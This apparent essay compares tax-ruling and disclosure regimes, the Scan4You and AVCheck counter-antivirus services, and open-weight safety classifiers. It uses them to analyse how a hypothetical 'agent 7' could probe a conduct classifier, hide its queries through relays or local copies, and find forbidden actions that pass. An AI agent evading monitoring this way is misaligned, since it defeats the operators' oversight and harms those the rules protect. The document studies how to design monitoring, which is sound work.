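A tax ruling gives people a reason to tell the truth that a free classifier doesn't. If agent 7 describes its plan falsely, it still learns how the classifier treats that description. A taxpayer who does the same gets a ruling on the wrong transaction, which won't hold up when an examiner reads it. Taxpayers must attach a relevant ruling to their tax return, and the examiner checks whether the facts were accurate and whether the taxpayer did what the request described. The IRS can therefore compare what the taxpayer asked about with what the taxpayer did, which the operator of an advisory classifier can't do.

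Other rules make probing harder. The IRS refuses to rule on hypothetical situations or on alternative versions of a plan. A request must also state whether the taxpayer or a related party has raised the same or a similar issue before, including in requests that ended without a ruling. The asker therefore does much of the work of linking related requests. Under such a rule, agent 7 or any other agent of retailer R would have had to mention agent 7's 09:15 question when asking again at 09:17. An agent could lie, but a taxpayer who lies in a request risks being prosecuted and losing the ruling.

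### Questions that people withdraw

A Belgian parliamentary inquiry into large tax frauds heard that some applicants to the country's tax rulings service submitted files to test its reaction and withdrew them when they sensed a negative answer. A Belgian Chamber of Representatives document from the 2010–2011 session recounts this.

US rules let taxpayers do something similar, learning the IRS's answer without having an adverse ruling on file. Before it issues an unfavourable ruling, the IRS tells the taxpayer its conclusion and generally allows ten days to withdraw the request. But the IRS keeps the papers, and it generally notifies the officials who would examine the taxpayer's return. It does not notify them if it had not yet formed an adverse opinion, or if the taxpayer states in writing that the transaction will not go ahead. The Canada Revenue Agency's compliance staff receive a copy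 of every withdrawal, according to the agency's *Advance Income Tax Rulings and Technical Interpretations* (2022).

The American exceptions probably make the notice better evidence. A company whose merger has collapsed can say so and avoid a notice. Most of the remaining taxpayers have been told "no" and haven't said they are giving up. A classifier's operator could likewise let an agent record that it has dropped a forbidden plan, and flag only agents that keep asking without recording this. But an ill-intentioned agent could falsely record that it has dropped a plan, and the operator has no tax return to check the record against.

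### Named and unnamed requests

HMRC, Britain's tax authority, has a clearance service for taxpayers who are uncertain how the law applies to them. Its checklist for applicants, *Annex A*, includes the taxpayer's name and tax reference, and an agent needs authority to act for the client. In Australia, an agent may also apply for a client, but the Australian Taxation Office says each private ruling is specific to one taxpayer.

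Canada also offers technical interpretations, which explain what a provision means in general. A request must name whoever is asking but need not identify a client.

| Service | Whose name the authority receives | What the answer is worth |
|---|---|---|
| US letter ruling | The taxpayer and other parties | The taxpayer can rely on it if the facts were right |
| Canadian ruling | The taxpayer | It binds the authority if the request omitted nothing material |
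| Canadian technical interpretation | The requester, who may be an adviser | It gives a general view and settles no one's tax |
| UK clearance | The taxpayer | The taxpayer can rely on it if the facts were right |
| Australian private ruling | The taxpayer | It binds the authority |

An authority that receives a request for a ruling learns who is planning what, and why. But when an adviser asks the Canada Revenue Agency for a technical interpretation, the agency may learn only that the adviser is interested in a provision. The adviser may have a client with a plan, or may be writing a textbook. The agency limits what anyone can do with this anonymity by keeping its answers general. It may also decline a request that seems to concern a proposed transaction, because a ruling would be more suitable.

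A conduct classifier could have the same two levels. Anyone could ask what a rule means, but an agent that wanted a verdict on a specific plan would have to name its principal. Honest newcomers could then learn the rules without registering. The difficulty is that enough general answers may add up to a specific one, and an agent can ask general questions much faster than an adviser can write letters. (The Canadian agency aims to answer within 90 business days.)

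People can also learn from rulings without asking for one. The American and Canadian authorities both release rulings with identifying details removed, and neither can tell from its request files who has read them. Reading a released ruling is a little like using a local copy of the classifier, and both are less reliable than asking directly. The Canada Revenue Agency warns that a seemingly minor difference in facts may lead to a different conclusion.

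### Why an aggressive plan goes to an adviser

A taxpayer with an aggressive plan has little to gain from asking HMRC for a ruling, because they would disclose the plan and get no protection. HMRC's *Find out about the Non-Statutory Clearance Service* states that HMRC won't approve tax planning, or advise on transactions that it thinks are meant to avoid tax. A newer British service for investment projects of at least £1 billion, due to open in July 2026, also excludes hypothetical cases and tests that depend on the taxpayer's purpose, according to Lexis+.

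A private adviser can compare several versions of a plan, discuss hypothetical cases and estimate the chance that a court would accept each version. Honest taxpayers want this help too, and they may also want reassurance that the authorities are reluctant to give. HMRC rejects requests to confirm that a position is correct, and the IRS generally won't rule on a point that published law already answers clearly. Consulting an adviser is therefore very weak evidence of bad intent. People who expect the authority to reject their plans have the most reason not to request a ruling, so the absence of a request is equally weak evidence of good intent.

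Professional secrecy protects what a client tells a lawyer to get legal advice, and what the lawyer answers. The usual justification is that people won't describe their affairs candidly if the state can read what they say, and a lawyer who doesn't know the facts can't help a client avoid breaking the law. The protection generally doesn't cover advice a client seeks in order to commit a crime or fraud.

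How far legal privilege extends beyond lawyers depends on the country. In *Prudential* (2013), the UK Supreme Court declined to extend it to accountants who give tax advice. American law gives authorised tax practitioners who aren't lawyers a similar but narrower privilege. It doesn't apply in criminal cases or to written communications that promote tax shelters.

### Making the adviser keep the record

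Governments have responded by imposing duties on the adviser. In the US, section 6111 of the Internal Revenue Code requires "material advisors" to file a description of any reportable transaction, a type the IRS considers open to abuse. Material advisors are people who earn more than a set amount from helping with such a transaction. Section 6112 requires them to keep a list of the clients they advised on it and give the list to the IRS on written request. An adviser who doesn't produce the list within 20 business days faces a penalty of $10,000 for each further day.

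The IRS therefore learns early that a scheme exists, and can get the names later if it decides the scheme matters. Clients must also report their participation, so the IRS can compare the two records. In *United States v. BDO Seidman* (2003), clients of an accounting firm tried to keep their names from the IRS by claiming privilege. A federal appeals court rejected the claim, partly because the law already required disclosure of participation in such shelters.

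American regulations also require the parties to report a transaction if the adviser charges a large enough fee and forbids the client to disclose how the scheme works, whatever its other features. With AI agents, an intermediary's promise to conceal its clients could likewise be a reason to examine the intermediary. The promise would be poor evidence about any one client, since honest companies also like confidentiality.

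The British disclosure regime dates from the Finance Act 2004. A scheme's promoter describes it to HMRC, receives a reference number and passes the number on to clients, who put it on their tax returns. Promoters also send HMRC lists of clients. The number lets HMRC link returns that involve the same scheme, even if the taxpayers have never met. If privilege prevents a lawyer from disclosing a scheme, the duty passes to the client.

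The EU directive DAC6 (2018) covers cross-border arrangements with certain features that suggest a risk of tax avoidance. Anyone who designs or markets such an arrangement, or knowingly helps with it, may count as an intermediary. The intermediary must report the arrangement and the taxpayers concerned to a national authority, which shares the report with other member states. If no intermediary has to report, the taxpayer must.

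### The limit set by lawyers' secrecy

DAC6 lets member states excuse intermediaries from reporting when it would breach professional privilege. But it originally required an excused lawyer to tell the other intermediaries that they now had to report. Flemish lawyers challenged this requirement, and the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on it in December 2022 (case C-694/20).

The Court held that the requirement violated the right to respect for private communications. A lawyer's notice would reveal to other advisers that the client had consulted this lawyer, and they would then pass the lawyer's identity to the tax authority in their reports. The fact that the client had consulted the lawyer was itself secret, even if nobody disclosed what they discussed. The Court also found the notice unnecessary, because the other advisers already had their own duty to report, and if they did not, the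 taxpayer had to report instead. It struck down the requirement to the extent that it made lawyers notify intermediaries who were not their clients.

In 2024, the Court confined the 2022 exception to lawyers (case C-623/22), so other professionals can't use it even if national law gives them a duty of secrecy. In another 2024 case, about a Luxembourg law firm (C-432/23), it held that this protection covers a lawyer's advice in any field of law, and that Luxembourg had gone too far by removing almost all tax advice from it.

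The 2022 reasoning would matter for a query log because an entry records that someone asked. Suppose a law firm's agent consults the conduct classifier about a client's plan. If the entry names the firm and the client, it reveals the consultation even if the operator deletes the question. European courts might not treat a private operator's log like a tax report, but a firm would have good reason to hesitate before using the classifier. The operator could let the firm ask without naming the client and require the client's own agents to identify themselves when they ask directly. That would protect the lawyer's duty of secrecy, but a client with bad intentions could hide its identity by asking through the firm.

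### What a count of disclosures can't measure

If disclosures fall, advisers may have stopped selling schemes or stopped reporting them. The same ambiguity makes it hard to work out the share of evaders from the query log alone.

The total number of people using a scheme can be estimated by comparing advisers' lists with a second source. Suppose ordinary audits find 40 users, and 30 of them are on the lists. The lists then cover about 75% of users, so if they contain 900 names, the total is about 1,200. This method works only if the auditors found the 40 without using the lists. If they started from the lists, they would find mostly people already on them and overestimate the coverage.

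Too many disclosures can also be a problem. An adviser who faces a heavy penalty for silence and none for an unnecessary report will tend to report when in doubt. Suppose cautious intermediaries raise the share of ill-intentioned agents that are flagged from 60% to 90%, but the share of honest ones from 0.1% to 5%. The weight of a flag, which is the ratio of these two shares, drops from 600 to 18. If one agent in 1,000 is ill-intentioned, a flagged agent then has only a 1.8% chance of being ill-intentioned, and about 50,000 honest agents in every million are flagged.

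### A service that relays agents' questions

Suppose agent 7 sends its questions about supplier T through a relay that serves 500 principals, and the log shows only the relay's name. If the operator knows only that one principal sent all the questions, each of the 500 has a 0.2% chance of being the sender.

A duty to keep a client list wouldn't help much if the list held only the 500 names. The American lists are more useful because they record who took part in a particular transaction. The relay would likewise have to record which principal sent which question, and the operator could then ask for the name behind the three entries about T. The other 499 principals could stay unnamed, which protects their privacy better than a log that identifies everyone from the start.

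This works only if the operator knows the sender is a relay. A relay that presents itself as an ordinary principal will seem to have very wide interests, but so will a large retailer, so breadth alone doesn't identify a relay. The operator also needs some power over the relay. DAC6 applies to intermediaries with a connection to the EU, such as residence or registration there, and leaves the reporting to the taxpayer when the adviser is elsewhere. A classifier's operator can't fine a foreign relay, but it can stop answering the relay's queries.

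The relay must also be independent of the principal asking the questions. If R runs the relay, R keeps the list of its own questions and can alter it. Common ownership may be hard to detect. Anthropic, for example, suspects MiniMax of running a reseller of model access through a shell company. Tax law partly remedies this problem by requiring the taxpayer to report too, because an honest adviser's list can then expose a dishonest client. But if the adviser and client are the same people, their reports will agree and provide little evidence.

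## Scan4You and AVCheck, scanners that promised not to report

Some malware authors used counter-antivirus services, intermediaries that ran their own copies of antivirus programs and promised to tell nobody what their customers had tested. These services offered the same kind of check as VirusTotal but, as long as they kept that promise, didn't pass new malware to the companies that would try to block it.

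### Sharing the cost of a private copy

The largest known service was Scan4You, which opened in 2009 and closed in May 2017. Most of what we know about how it worked comes from *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You* by Trend Micro, which sells antivirus software and watched the service for about five years. Scan4You checked files against more than 35 antivirus programs. A single scan cost $0.15, and $30 a month bought 100,000 scans.

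Each installed antivirus program was a copy of its maker's judgment about what counts as malware. The operators had to update each copy regularly, because an old version would pass files that a victim's newer version would stop. They also had to switch off or block the reports that these programs normally send to their makers. Trend Micro describes the difficulty of managing around 100 virtual machines (simulated computers running on shared hardware) with different antivirus products on them.

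Scan4You earned modest sums for this much work. Trend Micro estimates that it made about $15,000 a month in 2013 and perhaps two or three times as much later, far less than its operators could have made from bank fraud. If every customer in 2013 had been on the monthly plan, it would have had 500 customers. If upkeep cost $5,000 a month (an invented figure), each customer's share would have been $10, but a customer who wanted a private scanner would have had to pay the full $5,000.

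Some experienced groups did want their own scanner. Rove Digital, an Estonian gang that made money from fake clicks on advertisements, had one by 2009. Another group, known as Mevade, planned one, but Trend Micro doesn't know whether it was ever finished. Some public services may also have begun as one gang's tool, which the gang later opened to its associates and then to anyone who paid.

Sharing a copy costs each user less, but whoever runs it can see what everyone asks. Scan4You's customers had to trust its operators with unfinished malware, and the operators' reputation as criminals seems to have helped. Principals who wanted to avoid a conduct classifier's log could likewise each pay a little for someone to keep a private copy up to date, but that person could then log their questions.

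Some queries reached Scan4You through another intermediary. Smaller scanning services, a few of which served Spanish or German speakers, resold Scan4You's results under their own names. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*, the developer of Citadel, a kit for making malware, built a connection to Scan4You into the kit.

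### The questions that still reached Trend Micro

In April 2012 Scan4You announced that it would also check web addresses with Trend Micro's software. Attackers want to know whether antivirus programs already block the page that will deliver their malware. Trend Micro's ratings of web addresses can change within minutes, so the company keeps them on its own servers, and Scan4You's copy of the software had to query those servers about each address. Scan4You nevertheless promised on its website that no reports would go to antivirus developers.

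Trend Micro's researchers noticed the requests that summer while studying a group that attacked the computers of people who visited certain web pages. Minutes before the group used a new page, somebody in Latvia would check whether Trend Micro already blocked it. The same few machines sent requests about many other malicious pages, including some the researchers had never seen. They also regularly sent requests about a test address that contained the name Scan4You and led to no website. The operators used it only to check that their scripts still worked, and the researchers recorded these checks until May 2017.

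This is one way an operator can recognise a relay that presents itself as an ordinary user. Finding the test address was lucky, but the other clue could turn up more often. One source was asking about more malicious pages than a single group's attacks would easily explain.

Trend Micro's log recorded the relay's address rather than the customer's, but also the address of the page the customer was about to use. When that page appeared in an attack, the researchers could link the query to the attack. Hardly anyone except the attackers knows about such a page minutes before its first use, so the query is much better evidence than an early submission to the Anubis sandbox, which a victim could have made.

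According to Trend Micro's *Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Operators Convicted*, in many cases the company was also able to block the page before the attackers used it. By the time the attack began, the answer the customer had paid for was no longer correct. If a question revealed a gap in the rules, the operator of a conduct classifier could similarly ask the institution to close it.

File scans mostly stayed private because Scan4You could run them with programs it had already installed. Trend Micro received information about scanned files only during the limited periods when feedback was on. More generally, a local copy keeps private only the checks that need no current data from the operator. Downloading an update reveals less than a live check, because it shows that a copy exists but not what anyone is asking it.

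Suppose agent 7 has a local copy of the retailers' conduct classifier. It can use the copy to check whether a retailer may drop a supplier to please an official, because the association settled that question long ago. But if the answer depends on whether a court ruled on supplier T this morning, the copy may have to query the association. The association's log would then contain T's name and the time of the query, though not the rest of the plan. If R ended T's contract an hour later, an investigator would have a reason to ask why.

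The association could instead publish all new rulings every evening. Agents would then search the list on their own machines, and the log would contain nothing about T. So the operator partly decides how much a local copy reveals by choosing what to publish in full and what to give out one answer at a time. Publishing in full is better for honest agents that want privacy, but answers could be up to a day old.

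A trace of this kind is also most useful when users don't know about it. Trend Micro found no sign that Scan4You had warned its customers. VirusCheckMate, a rival with a similar arrangement, did warn its own. A customer who reads such a warning can use the service only to scan files, and then won't appear in the log of web-address checks.

### What the court records add

In a press release, Trend Micro (2018) credited its own expertise for the conviction in the Scan4You case and claimed a leading role in the fight against cybercrime. Its charts of Scan4You's use have no vertical scale because its data was only a sample, so outsiders can't check the volumes. Court records confirm much of the story but give less support to Trend Micro's account of its own part.

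Scan4You's two operators were Ruslans Bondars, who ran the technical side, and his childhood friend Jurijs Martisevs. The FBI had them arrested and extradited in 2017. Martisevs pleaded guilty in March 2018, and a jury convicted Bondars that May. The judge sentenced Bondars to 14 years in prison and put the losses at $20.5 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. One customer used Scan4You to test malware that later stole about 40 million card numbers from an American retailer. Citadel, the kit connected to Scan4You, infected more than 11 million computers.

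The Daily Beast reports that Martisevs agreed in a statement of facts that Scan4You had thousands of users and millions of malicious files. According to the plea documents, the attackers in a November 2013 retail breach submitted variations of their program to the service. Security researchers looked for the same practice among files sent to the Anubis sandbox.

An appeals court upheld the conviction two years later. In the opinion, *United States v. Ruslans Bondars*, Judge Diaz (2020) based his account of the men's intentions mainly on their messages to each other, Martisevs's testimony and the way they advertised. Trend Micro comes up only in a dispute over an FBI agent's evidence. The agent had testified that he traced Bondars through court orders and the contents of email accounts, but he conceded under cross-examination that he "may have" relied on information from Trend Micro.

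Both accounts can be true. Trend Micro says it had been in contact with the FBI since 2014, and its log could have helped start or direct the investigation. But the log showed only that certain machines sent queries about certain pages. Investigators needed other evidence to prove that Bondars was behind the service and knew what it was for.

Bondars's lawyers also claimed that Trend Micro had improperly accessed Scan4You's administration page and passed what it found to the FBI. They wanted to use this to show that people have legitimate reasons to want an anonymous scanner. The appeals court didn't decide whether the claim was true. If it was, some of Trend Micro's knowledge came from Scan4You's own records rather than from the requests that reached Trend Micro's servers.

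The only evidence that web-address checks leaked comes from Trend Micro. Diaz wrote that Scan4You didn't report results to antivirus companies, which fits the promise and most of the file scans but leaves out the web-address checks. Trend Micro's claim is still believable, since a company can easily log requests to its own servers.

### When a private scanner is a crime

Bondars argued that his service was legitimate and that he knew nothing of individual users' plans. Diaz compared him to a man who sold blank plastic cards to middlemen, knowing the cards would be turned into counterfeit credit cards, and whose conviction for aiding the fraud another court had upheld. Bondars and Martisevs advertised on hacking forums, called their product a malware scan, tested their own malware on it and discussed the danger of arrest. Anonymity was the service's key feature, but the conviction depended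 on what the two men knew and intended.

A company that ran private copies of a conduct classifier for law firms would be much harder to prosecute on these grounds, because it could say, probably truthfully, that its clients wanted to protect professional secrets. The law can act more easily against services that seek out wrongdoers as customers, and those services may also have the most ill-intentioned users.

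Where the law does apply, authorities can cut off many users by closing one shared service. Closing Scan4You cut off its direct customers and its resellers at once. If each customer had run a scanner locally, the FBI would have had to find them one by one.

### Where Scan4You's customers went

Trend Micro stopped receiving requests from Scan4You on 9 May 2017 and expected many of Scan4You's customers to move to VirusCheckMate. But web-address checks from VirusCheckMate stayed fairly flat through May and June. Trend Micro concluded in its research paper that most of Scan4You's customers seemed to have given up counter-antivirus services altogether. It said only that they seemed to have stopped using public ones in its shorter article on the convictions.

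The flat figures do count against a large move to VirusCheckMate. Scan4You was the bigger of the two, so if a quarter of its web-address checks had moved there, VirusCheckMate's total would have risen by more than a quarter. The figures can't tell us which of the other possibilities is true:

| What a former customer did | Would Trend Micro have seen more web-address checks from VirusCheckMate? |
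|---|---|
| Moved all testing to VirusCheckMate | Yes |
| Moved to VirusCheckMate but tested only files | No |
| Moved to another service | No |
| Built or joined a private scanner | No |
| Waited for Scan4You to return | No |
| Stopped testing | No |

The figures would be flat whether customers quit or went private, so they barely favor either explanation. The paper's word "altogether" goes further than the data. "Public" is better, but it still assumes customers hadn't moved to a public service that Trend Micro wasn't measuring.

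At least one such service was probably available. Trend Micro called VirusCheckMate the only major one still online, but The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* reported in 2025 that criminals had used AVCheck and its related sites for more than a decade. If that is true of AVCheck, it was already open when Scan4You closed.

Two months is also a short time to judge by. The Washington Post reported the charges against the two men in early July, so customers in May may have thought Scan4You had a technical fault and would be back. In June, Europol, the EU's police agency, announced six arrests and 36 interviews in an operation against customers of counter-antivirus and related services. Some people may have stopped testing for a while out of fear.

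The upkeep costs give some support to Trend Micro's conclusion, at least for small customers. Someone paying $30 a month was unlikely to start maintaining dozens of antivirus programs. An experienced group with money and staff could do so, and Rove Digital already had. So closing a shared service may well stop many beginners but move some of the most capable users to private setups where nobody can count them.

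### The customer list AVCheck kept

On 27 May 2025, Dutch, American and Finnish authorities took AVCheck offline. The Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* calls it one of the largest services of its kind. AVCheck took care not to share customers' files with security companies, according to Graham Cluley's *AVCheck, a malware developer’s best friend, has been shut down*. But the police seized its user database, which contained usernames, email addresses and payment details, according to Pandagle's *Operation Endgame* (2025). The police said the administrators "did not provide the security they promised".

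Investigators had already made undercover purchases from the seized sites. They also found email addresses and other data connecting the services to ransomware groups, which lock victims' files and demand payment, according to *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas. Investigators linked one person involved in developing the Ryuk ransomware to several accounts at multiple services for testing or disguising malware, according to court filings quoted by The Record.

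The police also set up a fake login page to "confront, warn, and deter" AVCheck's users. Tech Monitor reports that the page appeared before the takedown and warned visitors of the legal risks. Such a warning can also strengthen later evidence, because someone who reads it and then signs up with another counter-antivirus service can hardly claim to have thought such services were ordinary. The situation resembles that of a bank customer who takes back some cash after a teller mentions the reporting limit, and the same caution applies. An investigator would have to show that the person actually saw the warning, and people who take it seriously may move to a private tool instead of stopping.

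Dutch prosecutors said information from the 2025 operation prompted a separate investigation into a 33-year-old man, whom military police arrested at Schiphol airport on 11 January 2026. They suspect him and two of his companies of letting criminals test malware against antivirus programs, according to Blik op Nieuws' *Man (33) op Schiphol aangehouden in onderzoek naar cybercriminaliteit*. SC Media's *Suspected AVCheck mastermind arrested in Netherlands* describes him as AVCheck's suspected operator, but the prosecutors' statement, as quoted in the Dutch reports, does not.

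A seized customer list can also help estimate e, the share of ill-intentioned agents that avoid the log. In the earlier example, the conduct classifier's 60 correct flags were compatible with either 100 ill-intentioned agents or 1,000. Suppose police seize a private copy of the classifier and find 900 ill-intentioned agents among its users, none of which ever queried the public one. If the operator flags 60% of the ill-intentioned agents that ask openly, its 60 correct flags imply that about 100 asked openly. The total is then at least 1,000 and e is at least 90%, since the seized list leaves out any agent that runs its own copy.

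## Open-weight safety classifiers run on the agent's own machine

AI companies publish open-weight safety classifiers, which are models that judge whether a text breaks a set of rules. An agent that wants to check a planned action privately may need to download only one, whereas a malware author who wanted a private scanner had to keep dozens of antivirus programs up to date. Queries to a local copy leave no log to search, and the site that hosts the download can record at most who downloaded the file.

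Developers built these classifiers to judge what people and chatbots write to each other, so none is an official conduct classifier. But some can apply whatever rules the user gives them, including rules about how to treat suppliers.

### What anyone can download

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, with roughly 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The model takes a written policy and the content to judge, and returns a verdict with its reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). Users can change the policy by editing its text, without retraining the model. Developers have to retrain a traditional classifier when its policy changes, because it learns the policy only indirectly, from thousands of labelled examples.

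OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy of 400 to 600 tokens, about a page, with instructions, definitions, criteria and a few examples of content that breaks the rule and content that doesn't. For the retailers' rule, the policy might define political pressure and give one example that breaks the rule (dropping supplier T because an official wants it gone) and one that doesn't (dropping supplier S for six late deliveries). Agent 7 could then enter its descriptions from 09:17 and 09:18 as the content to classify. The model can output only a 1 or 0, or add the name of the rule and a short reason.

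Most other open classifiers come with their own definitions of harm. Mozilla's documentation page *Llama Guard* describes how Meta's classifier checks text against 14 hazard categories, from violent crimes to misuse of code interpreters. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* covers the current version, which also accepts images. Google DeepMind's *ShieldGemma 2* lists two generations of Google's classifier, and Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents Alibaba's.

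| Family | Parameters | Content | Policy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 or 120 billion | Text | Written by the user | In the format the user asks for, with reasoning |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | Text and images | Built-in categories | Safe, or unsafe with category codes |
| ShieldGemma 1 | 2, 9 or 27 billion | Text | A set of defined policies | Whether the text breaks a policy |
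| ShieldGemma 2 | 4 billion | Images | A set of defined policies | Whether the image breaks a policy |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | Text in 119 languages | Nine built-in categories | Safe, controversial or unsafe, with the category |

Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma 2 seem to have no successors as of October 2026, but other developers have released newer models. In July, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) introduced a classifier in two sizes, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. NVIDIA has a 4-billion-parameter model that can enforce a custom policy, according to *Opir* (2026). It isn't always clear whether a model's rules are fixed or custom. Llama Guard receives its list of categories along with the text, so a user can in principle swap the list, but *TRACE* (2026) counts no version of it as supporting custom categories.

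### Why honest companies run them

Local classifiers are fast, and they keep sourcing plans and clients' names private. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 classifiers and general-purpose models. On judging chatbots' answers, Qwen3Guard with 8 billion parameters took 0.13 seconds per item on a data-centre graphics processor and cost $0.086 per 1,000 items, or $0.011 when it processed many together. OpenAI's hosted GPT-5.2 took 1.12 seconds per item and cost $0.95 per 1,000. Qwen3Guard caught 95.8% of harmful answers and GPT-5.2 caught 95.4%.

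If retailer R's 1,000 agents each asked 20 questions a day, R would pay about $19 a day at the hosted price and $1.72 at the local one. But the local price seems to count only the time when the processor is working, which for R would be 43 minutes a day at an implied rate of about $2.40 an hour. Renting the processor all day would cost R nearly $60, so running a classifier locally saves money only for a company that has many questions or already owns the hardware.

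*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) notes that classifiers of this kind take seconds per item without a graphics processor. That is too slow for a busy chatbot but fast enough for an agent with three questions about supplier T.

Companies also run classifiers locally so they can audit them. A company that keeps the model file and the policy can repeat a check months later, whereas a hosted model may have changed by then. The reasoning from gpt-oss-safeguard can help an auditor see which rule the model applied. But OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that the reasoning may contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy, so the auditor still has to check it against the policy.

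### How often classifiers agree

If a local classifier always gave the official verdict, an agent could learn that verdict without leaving a record. The open models come close on clear cases. In a test by Waibl and colleagues, Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of the harmful requests and flagged none of the harmless ones, and no general-purpose model did significantly better. But the researchers deliberately left out borderline requests, which are the ones a probing agent would ask about.

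Tests with harder cases usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two judges agree on a share p of the items, and would agree on a share c by chance given how often each answers "unsafe", kappa is (p − c)/(1 − c). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *MUSE* (2026), *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) and *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) give figures for local classifiers, hosted models and people. (WildGuard in the table is an open-weight classifier with 7 billion parameters.)

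| Who is compared | Items | Agreement | Kappa | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard and hosted GPT-5.2, single exchanges | 1,175 | 98.3% | 0.65 | *MUSE* |
| WildGuard and hosted GPT-5.2, longer conversations | 290 | 62.1% | 0.28 | *MUSE* |
| WildGuard and people, longer conversations | 140 | 72.9% | 0.44 | *MUSE* |
| Hosted GPT-5 Nano and human labels, PKU-SafeRLHF | 16,422 | 91.9% | 0.84 | *Regime-Conditional Verification* |
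| Hosted GPT-5 Nano and human labels, WildGuardMix | 11,708 | 93.0% | 0.77 | *Regime-Conditional Verification* |
| Llama Guard and WildGuard | Not given | Not given | 0.66 | *RAG-Safety-Bench* |
| ShieldGemma and either of those two | Not given | Not given | 0.47–0.48 | *RAG-Safety-Bench* |
| Two people, safe or unsafe, Bengali | 300 | Not given | 0.59 | *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* |
| The same two people, four grades of harm | 300 | Not given | 0.29 | *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* |

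The 98.3% agreement in the top row overstates how closely the two match, because nearly all the items had the same label. Given the kappa of 0.65, they would have agreed on about 95% of the items by chance. In the longer conversations, WildGuard labeled 59% of the answers harmful and GPT-5.2 only 35%. Most of their disagreements were about answers that complied partly with a harmful request. When the researchers counted partial compliance as harmful too, agreement rose from 62% to 78%.

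Classifiers can also flag similar numbers of items without flagging the same ones. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, which tests chatbots that answer from retrieved documents, Llama Guard flagged 14% of the answers and WildGuard 20%. If these rates and the kappa of 0.66 describe the same answers, the two classifiers agreed on about 90% of them, but someone using Llama Guard to predict which answers WildGuard would flag would have missed about 39% of those flagged.

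Some of these differences come from what each classifier counts as unsafe. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had Llama Guard 3 and a Qwen model judge the same answers under three conditions. Llama Guard flagged 38, 45 and 41 answers, and the Qwen model flagged 10, 20 and 18. The Qwen model flagged an answer only if it provided the harmful content, while Llama Guard also flagged refusals that discussed the refused request in detail. Llama Guard also flagged 45% of the empty answers, apparently because of the request that preceded them.

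Human labels are an imperfect standard too. The two people who rated Bengali answers agreed with each other about as well as a Claude model agreed with each of them (0.67 and 0.56). *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that its developers reviewed 1,420 of the model's benchmark failures and concluded that 77% of the apparent misses were harmless items that the benchmark had wrongly labelled harmful. They found labelling errors in only 3% of the apparent false alarms. They were judging their own model's mistakes, but other evidence also suggests that test sets follow different policies.

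Qwen Team made that difference visible by adding the label "controversial". Its scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful items a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct:

| How Qwen3Guard's 8-billion model treats "controversial" requests | Score on Aegis | Score on OpenAI's moderation set |
|---|---|---|
| As unsafe | 91.4 | 68.8 |
| As safe | 76.0 | 81.3 |

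No single setting suits both test sets. The team also found that doubling the share of safe examples in the training data moved some borderline items from unsafe to safe. Two copies trained on the same official answers, but in different proportions, could therefore disagree on borderline items, the ones a probing agent needs them to get right.

### An open version beside its hosted original

OpenAI's tests are the closest thing to a direct comparison of copy and original. The company hosts a model called Safety Reasoner for its own use, and gpt-oss-safeguard is an open-weight version of the same approach. On an old public set of moderation examples, the two scored almost the same (82.9 and 82.8). A harder internal test counted an item as correct only if the model labeled it correctly under several policies at once. Safety Reasoner got 52.2% of the items right, the larger open model 46.3%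 and the smaller one 43.6%.

These figures measure accuracy, and OpenAI doesn't report how often the open and hosted models gave the same answer. Since 46.3% and 52.2% add up to less than 100%, the two models could in principle have been right about entirely different items. Their correct answers probably overlap a lot, because OpenAI developed both models in similar ways, but an agent would need to know how much they overlap to decide how far to trust the open model as a copy of the hosted one.

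Policies with exceptions seem much harder for the open models. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 conversations with written policies and asked for the exact set of broken rules, usually five to seven per conversation. Some policies had only independent rules. Others added exceptions that can waive a rule and conditions that can make one stricter. The hardest used a similar structure with invented terms, so that models couldn't rely on what they had learned in training.

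| Policy | Average number of rules | Larger gpt-oss-safeguard, whole policy | Larger gpt-oss-safeguard, one rule at a time | Hosted GPT-5.5, whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 16 | 38.6% | 46.5% | 54.0% |
| With exceptions and conditions | 29 | 2.0% | 42.3% | 35.3% |
| In invented terms | 33 | 0.2% | 8.0% | 12.9% |

A common error was to apply an exception because one phrase seemed to fit. Suppose the retailers' policy lets a member drop a supplier when a public authority lawfully orders it. A model might apply this exception because an official wrote to R about supplier T, even though the letter was only a political request.

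The test is stricter than a conduct classifier's task, since a model can name the wrong rules and still be right that an action is forbidden. The open model also did far better in the column for one rule at a time, where somebody had already matched the exceptions to their rules. An operator shouldn't assume from the 2.0% result that local copies are useless.

Google warns in its *ShieldGemma model card* that ShieldGemma 2 is highly sensitive to how the user describes the safety principles. Even a faithful paraphrase of the official policy may therefore produce different answers than the official text would.

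### What a near-copy leaves its user guessing

Suppose an agent has a local copy of the retailers' conduct classifier and 1,000 candidate actions, 80% of which are officially forbidden because the agent is looking for whatever it can get away with. The copy classifies 90% of each group correctly, so it passes 80 of the 800 forbidden actions and 180 of the 200 permitted ones. About 31% of the actions it passes (80 of 260) are therefore forbidden, and its answers don't show which ones.

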